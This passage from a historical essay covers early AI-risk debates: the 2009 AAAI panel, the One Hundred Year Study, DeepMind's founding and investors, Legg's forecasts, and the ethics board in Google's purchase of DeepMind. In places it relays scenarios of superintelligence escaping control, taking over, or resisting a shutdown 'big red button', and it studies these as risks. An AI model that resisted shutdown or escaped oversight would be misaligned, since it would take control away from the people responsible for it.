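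Hanson found this too convenient, because Yudkowsky had not written up his main arguments compactly for a standard journal or asked any of the panel's members for their reasons. Yudkowsky said that if Horvitz came to him with questions, he would send Horvitz his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, but that senior AI researchers would probably ignore him even if he made a huge effort to reach them.

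Hanson was right that a short summary is weak evidence about the quality of several months' discussion. But the panel had suggested sharing the reasons for its confidence, so it was fair to ask for them. The interim report mentions a forthcoming final report, but AAAI's page on the panel still has only the interim report and the slides from July.

Another commenter in the thread asked about incentives. If the panel had endorsed the popular fear, AI research might have lost funding, so members who found the argument plausible might have kept quiet or gone unmentioned. Horvitz's slides *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) give some support to the suspicion that the report hid a minority view. In them he summarised the panel as having had "differences" over the rise of superintelligence, whereas in 2009 he and Selman had written of "overall skepticism". Hindsight may have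 coloured this later recollection. On the same slide he listed advice, also absent from the 2009 report, to be ready for a jump in the abilities of machine learning.

The panel deserves credit for the research it asked for. Methods for verifying what a complex system will do are useful both to people who fear superintelligence and to those who only want a reliable autopilot. FLI's open letter of January 2015 cited the panel as an early effort of the same kind. Vinge was also fairly sympathetic. After *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman 2012) was reprinted in a scholarly collection, he commented that the most important means to a good outcome, in his opinion, were continued discussion and better tools for collaboration, which was one of the panel's themes.

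About five years after the panel, Selman recalled in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that members had wanted careful study but saw no great urgency, and that warnings from outside the field had struck them as alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. He said a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear after more than 50 years of work. Many older planning and reasoning methods had assumed they would be given a description of the surroundings, which a perceptual system could now supply. Researchers had not predicted this advance, and many had abandoned the neural networks that made it possible.

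By this account, researchers changed their minds because AI was improving faster, and he did not credit any new argument from Bostrom or Yudkowsky. The account also suggests that the panel's confidence had depended heavily on AI's slow progress. If so, the panel had less to say about what would happen once machines became very capable, which was what worried Yudkowsky.

### The One Hundred Year Study

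Horvitz thought that a single panel could not deal with all these questions, and he wanted a programme that would keep returning to them. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* (2015) describes how he took the idea to Stanford's president, John Hennessy, whom he knew as a fellow computer scientist. He proposed the programme in early 2014, and the university accepted it that June. On 15 December it announced the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100. Horvitz provided the initial funding, and he intended the endowment to last as long as Stanford does.

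Barbara Grosz of Harvard chaired a standing committee of seven. Four of the members, including Grosz and Horvitz, had been on the AAAI panel. Every five years the committee would recruit a study panel to report on how AI was affecting people and society. Russ Altman, a Stanford bioengineer on the committee, explained the choice of Stanford as host in Campus Technology's *New Stanford AI Study To Last 100 Years* (2015). He said Stanford would probably still be there in 50 or 70 years, although nobody could be sure what AI would mean by then.

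In his framing memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Horvitz proposed 18 topics, including privacy, law, warfare, jobs and the loss of control of AI systems. On loss of control, he asked whether a superintelligence that acted against human wishes was possible, how it might come about, and what people could do to make it less likely. In 2009 he and Selman had relayed a suggestion that scientists tell the public how improbable such outcomes were, but the memo treats the matter as more of an open question.

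Horvitz was still not alarmed. He wrote that people were dying because useful AI was being adopted slowly, for example in hospitals, and that such delays would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced. That comparison holds only if the chance of losing control is very small, since human extinction would kill far more people than any delay. He also worried that fear of losing control might slow or stop important research. He thought anxieties needed attention even if they were unwarranted, and that studies could reduce them by showing that the feared outcome was infeasible or by finding ways to prevent it. A programme meant partly to calm people may be slow to find bad news, though Horvitz allowed that it might find some.

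Muehlhauser, at MIRI, told supporters that two of the 18 topics covered his institute's own problem of how to control a superintelligence. He presumably meant the topics on loss of control and on safety and autonomy. He could not say how soon researchers funded by the programme would study them. Thrun, a member of the sceptical 2009 panel, was much blunter when a reporter asked him about the new study. "My take is that A.I. is taking over," he said in *A Century-Long Study of the Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (2014), adding that the few humans still in charge would be in charge "less and less".

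The committee had planned the first report for late 2015, but it came out in September 2016. The report found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. However, the committee had asked for a report on the next 15 years in a typical North American city, which left little room for the questions about superintelligence in Horvitz's memo.

### Gates and Horvitz in January 2015

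Horvitz won AAAI's Feigenbaum Prize for his research. In an online video marking the award, he said of the concern that people might lose control of some kinds of AI, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." The BBC reported the remark in January 2015 under the headline *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*.

His reason was that people would be very proactive about how they deployed AI systems. He was therefore predicting that precautions would succeed, not that AI would be safe without them. He did accept privacy as a concern, since AI systems would draw ever deeper inferences about their users. He also said that AI would be the next, and perhaps the last, enduring battlefield among the major IT companies. Joy had warned in 2000 about companies developing dangerous technologies under competitive pressure, and Horvitz did not explain in these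 remarks how competing companies would find time to be careful.

On 28 January Bill Gates, who had co-founded Microsoft but no longer ran it, answered questions on Reddit. A user asked him how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Quartz reported the exchange in *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary*. Gates expected that machines would first do a lot of jobs without being superintelligent, which should be positive if people managed it well. He thought that a few decades later their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern. He agreed with Elon Musk and wrote that he did not "understand why some people are not concerned".

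Gates did not call for AI development to stop. A week before the Reddit session, he told an interviewer that he was not trying to "stop things or slow things down", according to Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015). Cosmos reported that he also used the session to outline Microsoft's near-term plans for AI.

HuffPost UK presented it as a quarrel, with the headline "Microsoft: 'AI Isn't A Threat'. Bill Gates: 'Yes It Is'". Neither man had used those words. In April, Horvitz said on the radio programme Science Friday that he and Gates had recently discussed the subject at length. He said they had agreed that it needed attention and that the press had read too much into a few words. In *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*, Galef (2015) reported the broadcast for FLI, which wanted to show that experts agreed. The account is Horvitz's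 alone, but it is plausible, because someone can expect a danger to be averted and still want people to work on averting it. This combination of views also separated Horvitz from research leaders who rejected the warnings outright. Neither he nor Gates gave a probability, so it is hard to tell how much they disagreed.

There is no evidence that either statement changed Microsoft's research. Horvitz said in January that more than a quarter of his unit's attention and resources now went to AI, but he meant AI work in general, which had helped to produce the company's voice assistant, Cortana. He worked on long-term risk at a scientific society and a university. Neither he nor Gates used these statements to ask Microsoft for a safety programme or a limit on its research.

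## DeepMind as a start-up, and why its investors paid for it

On 31 October 2009, eight months after Horvitz's panel met at Asilomar, Shane Legg gave a lecture called "Machine Super Intelligence" to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. Most of the panel had doubted that people would lose control of intelligent machines, but Legg finished with a scenario in which that might happen by the early 2020s. A year later, he co-founded DeepMind, which set out to build such a machine.

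### The Halloween scenario

Legg's interest went back about ten years. He told TIME in 2023 that he had read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* while working as a software engineer, and had expected human-level AI in about 2028 ever since. The same book had frightened Bill Joy. Legg took the forecast seriously enough to start a doctorate in Switzerland in 2003, and by 2009 he was a postdoctoral researcher at University College London (UCL).

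The events site Upcoming advertised a talk that would begin with what intelligence is, move on to AIXI, and end with whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent by Marcus Hutter, who had supervised Legg's doctorate. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer can do this calculation, but researchers had built an approximation. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, reported that the approximation could already learn noughts and crosses, paper-scissors-rock and Pac-Man without built-in strategies.

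On his last slide, Legg assumed three things about the early 2020s:

- Desktop computers capable of a petaflop, or a thousand trillion operations a second, would be widely available.
- AI researchers would have powerful algorithms that could explain and replicate deep belief networks, a type of neural network.
- Neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

Legg expected that many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, and that the most promising would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than desktops. An almost human-level program might suddenly become superintelligent on one of these machines, with unpredictable results. He expected that nobody would have a practical theory of Friendly AI by then.

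The leap from a thousand times more computing power to superintelligence is the weakest step, because extra power may bring diminishing gains. Wood was more interested in what to do about the scenario. He thought it would be very hard to move researchers from other kinds of AGI into Friendly AI, since they worked independently in many countries, and reckless to rely on AGI arriving late. One of his readers doubted that anybody could create Friendly AI until they understood AGI, and by then it might be too late.

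Sebastian Mallaby, author of the 2026 Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine*, believes that a lecture by Legg in 2009 "caused the foundation of DeepMind". In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, he told Ferriss about the video of the lecture, in which someone in the audience asks how to stop the machines and Legg repeats the question, almost giggling. Mallaby also told the online magazine Persuasion that Legg and Hassabis met "at a safety lecture". He probably means the Halloween lecture, although he remembers its forecast as 2030.

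Hodson wrote in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to the Singularity Summit of August 2010 because he wanted money from one of its backers. If "a year" is accurate, he started looking for money about two months before the Halloween lecture, so the lecture can't have given him the idea of raising money, though it may have helped to give him a co-founder.

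### Why they started a company

Hassabis was born in London in 1976 and at 13 was the second-best chess player in the world for his age. He designed video games, ran his own studio, Elixir, until he closed it in 2005, and then took a doctorate in neuroscience at UCL. Mallaby says that Hassabis had been obsessed with building powerful AI since he was 17, and that he would have been happy to do it at a university but couldn't, so he had to found a company.

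Part of the trouble was AGI's poor reputation. Legg recalled that many people found talk of its arrival "completely bonkers", and UnHerd's *Demis Hassabis* (2026) calls DeepMind's ambition outlandish by the standards of 2010. University groups depend on grants, and a committee of specialists is unlikely to fund a project that most of them find absurd. A company can survive with the backing of one rich investor, even if nearly everyone else turns it down.

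Hassabis also wanted more people in one place than a university post would have allowed him to hire. He alluded to the Manhattan Project while recruiting. According to Mallaby, quoted in a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis had in mind an elite band of scientists in a secluded research centre, working only on creating safe superintelligence. Mallaby calls this the "singleton" scenario, meaning one project and no race.

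Hassabis and Legg brought in Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis, as the third founder. They officially founded DeepMind on 15 November 2010 and worked in the attic of a terraced house on Russell Square, across the road from UCL. Unlike Webmind, where Legg had worked, DeepMind had no side products to sell, so its founders needed investors who would pay for research alone.

Hassabis already knew how hard it was to raise money in London. Mallaby said in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations that when Hassabis was trying to finance a company in the 1990s, a self-described venture capitalist took him to lunch, gave him far too much alcohol and offered him a job as a currency trader. The plan he took to investors in 2010 was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. "And people were quite confused," he recalled at Stanford (McDowell, 2026). The closest he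 had come to a real investor was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who told Mallaby that AGI had a deeply religious side and was a search for "God's algorithm".

### The approach to Peter Thiel

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, ran the venture-capital firm Founders Fund and was one of the main backers of the Singularity Summits. Hodson writes that Hassabis's 2010 lecture was an "alibi" and that what he really needed was one minute with Thiel.

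In his lecture, Hassabis rejected two established approaches to AGI. He thought the mind was too subtle for researchers to write down its rules by hand. He also thought that copying the brain's physical networks was a mistake, like studying a computer's transistors to learn how Microsoft Excel works. He proposed copying the brain's general methods, such as replaying the day's experiences during sleep to extract general principles from them. The name DeepMind first appeared in public in the corner of his opening slide.

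Hassabis has said that he planned to use chess to interest Thiel. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which relies on The New York Times, reports that he went to a party at Thiel's house and told him that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, two pieces with the same nominal value. DeepMind has repeated the claim that chess helped him raise money.

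Thiel explained the investment to Mallaby in terms of Hassabis's character. He thinks founders with a mission tend to have one company in them, and Hassabis's was the one that would build AGI. Investors like such people because they don't give up. Mallaby gives much of the credit for the investment to Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund who had championed its investment in SpaceX and was looking for the next Elon Musk. Thiel was interested but kept his distance. Other partners objected that Hassabis refused to leave London, and Nosek promised to fly there for board meetings.

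Yudkowsky is often credited with introducing Hassabis to Thiel. This is plausible, since the Summit was the Singularity Institute's conference and Thiel helped to pay for it. It is also compatible with the chess story, because Hassabis would still have needed a topic of conversation after being introduced. All these accounts are later recollections, and everyone in them has since had reason to be pleased that they were there. Hassabis declined to be interviewed by Hodson, most of whose 25 sources were anonymous, but he spoke to Mallaby for more than 30 hours, according to Unsupervised Learning's *Unpacking DeepMind's Quest for SuperIntelligence with Demis Hassabis' Biographer*. Mallaby's book is therefore a better guide than Hodson's account to how Hassabis sees the events, though not necessarily to what others thought of him.

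### The money

Hodson reports that DeepMind raised £2m, of which Thiel contributed £1.4m. Mallaby says that Founders Fund paid $2m for half the company. The £1.4m and the $2m are probably the same payment, because £1.4m was worth about $2.2m in 2010 and Hodson may have named Thiel rather than the firm. If so, Founders Fund supplied 70% of the money, and the other investors contributed the remaining £600,000.

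Later rounds were harder to raise. Founders Fund let partners follow their own convictions, because Thiel thought voting would produce a portfolio of middling companies that nobody objected to. But as the sums grew, Nosek's colleagues began to ask what DeepMind's product would be. Hassabis thought the question showed they didn't understand AGI, which he expected to change or replace every product. Nosek kept assuring him that the firm would lead the next round. It backed out of leading the third round at the last minute, though it still invested.

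*Book review* says that Thiel had given up on further investment by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds "too mainstream" a bizarre thing to say in 2012. It is less bizarre if Thiel meant neural networks, which had just had great success in image recognition, especially since he invested on the principle that other people should disagree with him.

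Hassabis later said he was "fed up with scrambling around" to justify what he considered the biggest thing of all time (quoted from Mallaby's book in Hindustan Times' *Sir Demis Hassabis*). That helps explain why he sold the company to Google in January 2014. Hodson puts the early investors' return at 5,000%, which would have turned £1.4m into about £71m.

### What the investors wanted

Thiel, whose firm supplied most of DeepMind's first money, said at the 2009 Singularity Summit that he feared a robot uprising less than a singularity that took too long to arrive. He thought the world needed new technology to escape economic decline. Before an earlier Summit, in an article that Chess Daily News reposted, he had said that inventions could serve good or evil and that an Orwellian state might use this technology. His concern there was that people would misuse it, while Legg feared the machine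 itself and worried that it would arrive before anyone had made it safe.

This difference need not have bothered the founders. Even if Thiel wanted AGI for growth and Legg wanted it built safely, both could favour hiring good researchers in London. The difference would matter only if safety required DeepMind to slow down, because an investor with Thiel's views would have had little reason to agree to that. Nosek seems to have had simpler motives. He admired Hassabis and wanted another investment like SpaceX.

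Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, came much closer to Legg's view. He thought AI might destroy humanity, and he invested partly to have some influence over how DeepMind handled safety. A small shareholder can ask questions, make introductions and argue, but he usually cannot stop a research programme, and if he sells in protest he loses whatever influence he had.

Musk met Hassabis in 2012, and Mallaby dates Musk's public terror of AI from that meeting. After DeepMind's sale to Google, Musk said he had invested to keep an eye on the field, not for a financial return. He was known for warning about AI by then, but his actions at the time of the investment are consistent with that explanation. He also invested in Vicarious, a Californian start-up that hoped to reach AGI by borrowing ideas from the brain and that had other investors in common with DeepMind. He could learn more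 about how fast the field was moving from two companies than from one.

Some of DeepMind's backers also funded a second team, at Vicarious. An ordinary investor who expected AGI to be valuable but didn't know who would build it would also have bought shares in both, so the overlap can't show the backers' real motive. It does show that they weren't following Hassabis's plan to gather the best people in a single project.

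According to *Book review*, Musk boasted to Larry Page of Google about his stake in DeepMind, which may have helped prompt Google's interest in buying the company.

### What Legg believed in 2011

DeepMind was less than a year old when Legg answered the questions Alexander Kruel was sending to AI experts. His replies are the best record of what a founder thought about AI risk during the start-up years, because he wrote them before DeepMind was sold and before the subject was respectable.

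Kruel asked Legg by what years he gave a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no global catastrophe. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. On 31 December 2011 he wrote on his blog that his forecast was unchanged. He gave it as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, with its peak in 2025 and its mean in 2028. A curve of that shape starting in 2011 reaches 90% in about 2036, 14 years earlier than the date he had given Kruel, so he was evidently surer of the middle of his forecast than of its end. He also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned.

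Kruel then asked how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. Legg thought humans would probably go extinct eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but he distinguished between extinction within a million years of human-level AI and extinction within one year. For the one-year period he said, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. Kruel had asked only about badly done AI, so this was not Legg's overall estimate of the chance that AI would kill everyone. The range is still startling, because Legg was hiring people to build AI. He thought prolonged suffering was unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do so efficiently.

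He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and ranked an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens.

He was less sure than Yudkowsky that a machine would suddenly improve itself. He expected that the people who had built a human-level AI, and understood how it worked, would make it significantly superhuman themselves. This matters for safety because a team scaling up its own AI can decide to stop. After that, he thought, the machine would probably begin to improve itself, which might be very fast or might prove impossible, because each gain in intelligence could need far more computing power than the last.

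When Kruel asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI, Legg called it a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was, how to measure it or how a human-level AI would work, so he asked how they could make one safe. He thought they could usefully study some theoretical questions in advance, but that abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI. One reader of the interview replied that understanding a kind of machine is not the same as building it. Researchers could study a range of designs, verify that the range was safe, and only then experiment within it. That is a good answer if designs can be understood on paper, but the neural networks that DeepMind went on to use are very hard to understand even after training.

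Legg wanted much more money for work on AI risk, but he did not think money was the main obstacle. He said the subject would stay on the fringe until people took seriously that human-level AI could arrive in their lifetimes. That prospect also made him uneasy, because large companies or governments might then secretly panic and start an arms race.

Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist, was asked what milestone would show that human-level AI was within about five years. He found the question difficult, but said that people would be getting close when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from what it saw and apply what it had learned in one game to another. DeepMind had chosen games as its testing ground, so its researchers were working towards the milestone he described.

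### Telling job applicants

Legg also raised the subject in job interviews. He told TIME that he often talked to applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and the risks it could pose, to "see how they react to it". Lila Ibrahim, who became DeepMind's chief operating officer, said her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future.

This was unusually candid, so some of the staff had heard the worst case from a founder before they signed anything. But it was weaker as a safety measure than it looks. Legg said he wanted to find out how comfortable applicants were thinking about things far beyond the current state of the art. This test removes people who think AGI is silly, and it may also put off people who are too frightened of it to join. Those who remain believe AGI is possible and are willing to help build it, but they would not necessarily want to stop if something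 went wrong.

Legg later led DeepMind's technical work on safety. A 2017 profile, which the website NZEDGE reposted as *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, gives the example of a "big red button" for switching off machines that behave in unwanted ways. Omohundro's chess robot raises the same problem.

### Building it first in order to make it safe

Legg's and Hassabis's views together form an argument for founding DeepMind. AGI is likely within a few decades, whoever builds it. Nobody can work out how to make it safe without knowing roughly what it will look like, so the people building it are best placed to do safety work. Those people should therefore be careful, and far enough ahead of everyone else to take their time in the final stages.

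The Singularity Institute had begun with much the same plan. Goertzel also wanted to learn about safety by building AI, but he was far less worried than Legg.

Events supported the claim that AI would advance with or without DeepMind. The company had no part in the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012, and Google and Facebook would have wanted neural networks even if Hassabis had stayed in neuroscience. If AI was going to advance anyway, adding one more careful team did little harm and might have done a lot of good.

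Legg expected the Halloween scenario, in which AGI arrives before a theory of how to make it safe. A company that works on both makes both arrive sooner, and it helps only if it brings the theory of safety forward by more. DeepMind hired mainly to build AGI. It could still have helped if, as Legg believed, experiments with real systems taught researchers far more about safety than theory could. But this was uncertain, and Legg himself had said that nobody could estimate the odds of extinction.

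Legg has since become more hopeful. In 2023 he still gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, but he also gave a 70% chance that the safety problem would be solved by then. If the two were independent, the chance of having human-level AI by 2028 without a solution would be 15%. They are surely not independent, and it is hard to say whether 15% is too high or too low, because faster progress leaves less time for safety research but also gives researchers better systems to study.

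The plan also required DeepMind to keep a lead over its rivals, which is hard for a start-up. A team two years ahead can spend up to two years on safety before its rivals catch up, but only if they don't know how close it is to AGI. To pay its researchers, DeepMind had to persuade very rich people that AGI was possible and would be enormously important. Each of them was then free to finance someone else, and Musk went on to help found a rival, OpenAI. Legg had worried that companies would panic and start an arms race, and DeepMind's success could trigger one.

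Mallaby noticed that founders of later AI companies also said their companies would be safer than existing ones, which he called "a competitive safety thing". They can't all have been right. If believing oneself more careful than others is reason enough to build AGI, then everyone who believes it will build, including those who are mistaken. The mistaken founders are little better than the overconfident builders Yudkowsky had feared in 2006.

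The importance of safety as a motive can also be overstated. Hassabis had wanted to build AGI since he was a teenager, and his two-step plan for investors did not mention danger. Fear of AI explains why Legg discussed extinction with job applicants and why Tallinn invested, but it probably influenced how Hassabis hoped to build AGI more than whether he would try.

Yudkowsky and Tallinn both came to doubt whether they had been right to help DeepMind. By the founders' own reasoning, the answer depends on whether the company did more to make AI safe than to speed up its development, and on whether the founders could still choose caution once someone else owned the company.

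## Google's purchase of DeepMind and the safety board

On 26 January 2014 the technology news site The Information reported that Google was buying DeepMind for more than $500m and had beaten Facebook to the deal. Its two unnamed sources said that Google had also agreed to set up an ethics board to make sure that nobody abused the technology. Google had not mentioned a board when it announced the purchase. DeepMind's founders were worried about AI and had made the board a condition of selling.

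Neither company has published the contract. Hodson learned about it from anonymous sources, and much of what is known about the bargaining comes from Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, which relies heavily on interviews with the founders. The founders were recalling events from more than ten years earlier, and they had a motive to remember fighting hard for safety because the board they obtained did so little.

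### Two buyers

Google's interest began with Larry Page, its co-founder and chief executive at the time. Musk had put $5m into DeepMind to keep watch on it. Isaacson (2023) writes in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* that Musk described the company to Page a few weeks after Hassabis had warned Musk about superintelligent machines. According to View from the Wing, a travel blog with little authority on AI, Page saw a DeepMind video on a private flight with Musk and Luke Nosek in 2013. The video showed a program playing the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock down a wall of bricks. The program had learned to tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it, where the ball destroyed bricks much faster. Both accounts may be true, and in both Page became interested in DeepMind through investors who soon tried to keep him from acquiring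 it.

Page approached DeepMind in 2013, and Hassabis spent much of that year negotiating. For three years he had explained to financiers why a company working on AGI did not need a product, but he would not have to explain this to Page. Page's father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and according to Hodson, Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company.

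Hodson also writes that Hassabis did not need to sell. DeepMind had plenty of cash, and he had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. This is hard to reconcile with his trouble raising money. The company probably could have survived for a while, but not matched the computing power that Google or Facebook could give its researchers.

Mustafa Suleyman demanded an independent board. According to Mallaby, Suleyman has admitted that he bluffed about DeepMind's billionaire backers during the negotiations. The admission suggests that the founders were in a weaker position than Hodson's account implies. It also makes their demand more impressive, because they were asking a buyer to accept limits on its own property when they could not be sure of finding other funding for their research.

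Google agreed to the safety board, while Facebook's negotiator dismissed the question of governance. Patrick Pichette, Google's chief financial officer at the time, later recalled comparing AI to atomic energy. Nuclear reactors are expected to have inspectors, so an executive who thought of AI that way would not have found the request for a safety board strange. However, Pichette gave this account after the comparison had become commonplace.

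### What the founders gave up for it

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who had invested in DeepMind because he feared AI, believed the founders took less money to get the board. In The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, published about three years after the sale, he said that to the best of his knowledge Google's offer "wasn't the best one on the table in pure financial terms". DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral board to oversee its future work. Tallinn also said he had not known the details of the negotiations.

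*Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), a notice from Legg's former university in Switzerland, USI, by contrast cites analysts approached by the Financial Times who said that Google had offered better terms than Facebook. The two accounts can be reconciled if "terms" covered more than the price. Alan Eustace, a former senior vice-president at Google, has since indicated to TIME that Hassabis accepted the purchase on the understanding that Google would develop AI ethically. That fits Tallinn's version, but Eustace was on the buyer's side and may have been inclined to believe a flattering explanation of why Google was chosen.

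If both bids were public, the difference between them would show how much money the founders were willing to give up for Google's conditions. That figure would overstate what they gave up for the safety board alone, because they also wanted to stay in London and to have an owner who believed in AGI, whether or not he was careful.

Academic ethicists soon noticed how odd the arrangement was. In February 2014, IEET's *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* compared DeepMind to someone who makes sure a customer will be a responsible gun owner before selling him a gun. The comparison is apt, and it also shows the difficulty, because a seller can refuse to hand over the gun but has no say in what happens after the sale. DeepMind's founders would work for Google after the sale, and they wanted to keep a right to object once they could no longer refuse to sell.

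### Musk and Nosek try to stop the sale

Musk was dismayed to hear at the end of 2013 that Google was about to buy DeepMind. He and Page had been arguing about AI for months. He and Nosek tried to stop the sale by raising enough money to buy DeepMind themselves. Isaacson writes that the two slipped away from a party in Los Angeles and talked to Hassabis over Skype for an hour from a closet. Musk argued that Page should not control the future of AI.

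Hassabis sold to Google despite a hurried offer from Musk and Nosek. Nosek's own firm had already declined to lead DeepMind's third funding round, and the two men's offer could not have included data centres. Accepting it would also have meant involving Musk, who had strong opinions about how to run a company and was already running Tesla and SpaceX.

Musk's failed bid for DeepMind suggests that its early investors had little influence. He saw the sale to Google coming and thought it dangerous, but as a shareholder with $5m in the company, he could only phone and argue against it. He objected to Page having final control over AI, but his own bid would have given the same control to him and one other investor.

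### The terms

The best figure for the price Google paid for DeepMind is about $650m, though press reports disagreed. The Information reported more than $500m, others reported about $400m, and the Guardian gave £400m, about $660m at the January 2014 exchange rate. Hodson later wrote $600m.

Google accepted three conditions to buy DeepMind. DeepMind would stay in London and operate as a separate unit, Google would not use DeepMind's work for military or intelligence purposes, and there would be an ethics and safety board.

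The military ban was much simpler than the safety board. It named uses that Google had to avoid, so an engineer asked to adapt DeepMind's software for a missile would know that Google was breaking its word. The founders could not write a similar rule against building an unsafe AGI because nobody knew which designs would be unsafe, as Legg had told Kruel in 2011. A board let the founders put off the decision until someone understood the problem, and settle in advance who would make it.

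Don Harrison, who negotiated for Google, saw this structure as a serious problem. A company that buys another for hundreds of millions of dollars normally gets everything the other company owns, including whatever it invents later. Under this structure, Google would pay for all of DeepMind's research, but a committee would decide what happened to the one result that would make the purchase worthwhile, and Google's shareholders might reasonably have questioned the deal.

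Google had several reasons to accept. Facebook also wanted DeepMind, and there were few other groups of researchers like it. Page wanted the company for its work on AGI, so it would have been hard for him to argue that AGI was too far-fetched to need a clause in the contract. Above all, Google gave up nothing at the time, because it had promised to share control of a technology that did not exist and that most experts thought was decades off. In January 2014 DeepMind's best-known achievement was a program that played Atari games, and as Hodson points out, it would have failed at Breakout if somebody had moved the bat slightly higher up the screen. Google could use DeepMind's methods in its existing products straight away.

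### What the board could do

In 2019, Hodson gave the clearest account of the board's powers. He reports that in the year before the sale the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior barristers in London had drawn up. According to one person familiar with the transaction, the agreement gave an Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology that DeepMind created and barred Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. That person insisted that the board had solid legal backing. Another source, close to both companies, said that all three DeepMind founders sat on it. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

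If that is right, the founders had won a major concession on paper. Bill Joy had asked for an oath and inspections and got neither, and Horvitz's panel had recommended research. Google had apparently agreed to give up sole control of what could be its most valuable invention because a few people thought it might be dangerous.

But the agreement, as Hodson describes it, depends on somebody deciding that AGI has arrived. Researchers disagree about what would count as AGI, and a company that improves its programs a little every year may never produce one that everyone agrees is the first AGI. Until somebody made that decision, Google could use each new program as it liked, except for military work. It is not known who was supposed to decide, or what would happen if Google and the board disagreed.

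Nothing in Hodson's account suggests that the board could slow down research, either. In 2009, Legg had worried that AGI would arrive before anyone had a practical theory of how to make it safe. A board that takes charge of AGI once it exists is too late to help with that. It could usefully keep a dangerous machine out of Google's products, but Omohundro and Bostrom argued that such a machine might be hard to control even inside the laboratory.

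The founders' presence on the board protected DeepMind from Google but did much less to protect anyone from a mistake by DeepMind, because the people most likely to be overconfident about its AI would be among those judging whether it was safe. To guard against that, the board needed members who had not built the AI and did not stand to gain from it.

DeepMind's dependence on Google's money also limited the board. Google was DeepMind's only shareholder and paid its bills, and DeepMind lost £282m in 2017 alone. If the board had taken control of an AGI over Google's objection, it would have owned the rights to a program it could run only on Google's computers, with staff Google paid. The board might have won in court, but it would have needed to keep operating during the case.

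The founders' best protection was probably their staff. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, and he thought Google was better off having them work for it by proxy than losing them to Facebook or Apple. Google would have had to take a threat to resign together seriously. But resigning could have cost the founders and early employees a lot of money, because they had to stay for some years to collect everything they were due from the sale. Hodson put Hassabis's stock at about £100m, and a source told him that Alphabet, the parent company that Google created in 2015, had made the founders wait two more years to collect in full.

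### The meeting at SpaceX

Page at first agreed to what Isaacson calls a "safety council", with Musk as a member. It met at SpaceX headquarters in August 2015, about a year and a half after the sale. Page and Hassabis attended, along with Google chairman Eric Schmidt, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and a few others. Isaacson seems to place the meeting before Musk's conversation with President Obama in May 2015, but he gives no date for the meeting.

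The meeting reached no conclusion, and it is hard to see how it could have. Page thought that machines surpassing people would just be the next stage of evolution, while Musk thought it might end everything he valued. A safety board whose members disagree about whether the worst case is bad has no common standard for judging risk. A committee of engineers with no interest in philosophy might have made more progress, since they could at least have discussed how to test a program before using it.

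The membership was also odd for a board that was supposed to be neutral. Page and Schmidt ran the company it was meant to restrain, and Hassabis ran the laboratory it was meant to oversee. Musk, who was now hosting the board, had tried to prevent the sale that led to its creation. Of the people Isaacson names, only Hoffman had no obvious stake in the outcome of the argument, though he was a technology investor.

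Musk decided that the council was, in Isaacson's words, "basically bullsh-t". That December he helped launch OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind, and Hoffman was among its donors. After that, Google could hardly have kept discussing its AGI plans in front of them, whatever anyone had thought of the first meeting. DeepMind's founders had looked for board members among the few powerful people who took AI risk seriously, and in 2015 those people were likely to start their own labs.

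Isaacson says that this was the council's only meeting. But in January 2016, five months later and two years after the sale, a Guardian reporter asked Hassabis about the ethics board, which was supposed to govern AGI, and he answered, "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well." He said that its purpose for the moment was to educate its members and that it had done nothing major enough to announce. He may have been giving a favorable account of the SpaceX meeting, or he may have meant a different group, since Hodson's sources still spoke in 2019 of a board that included the three founders.

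### The secret membership

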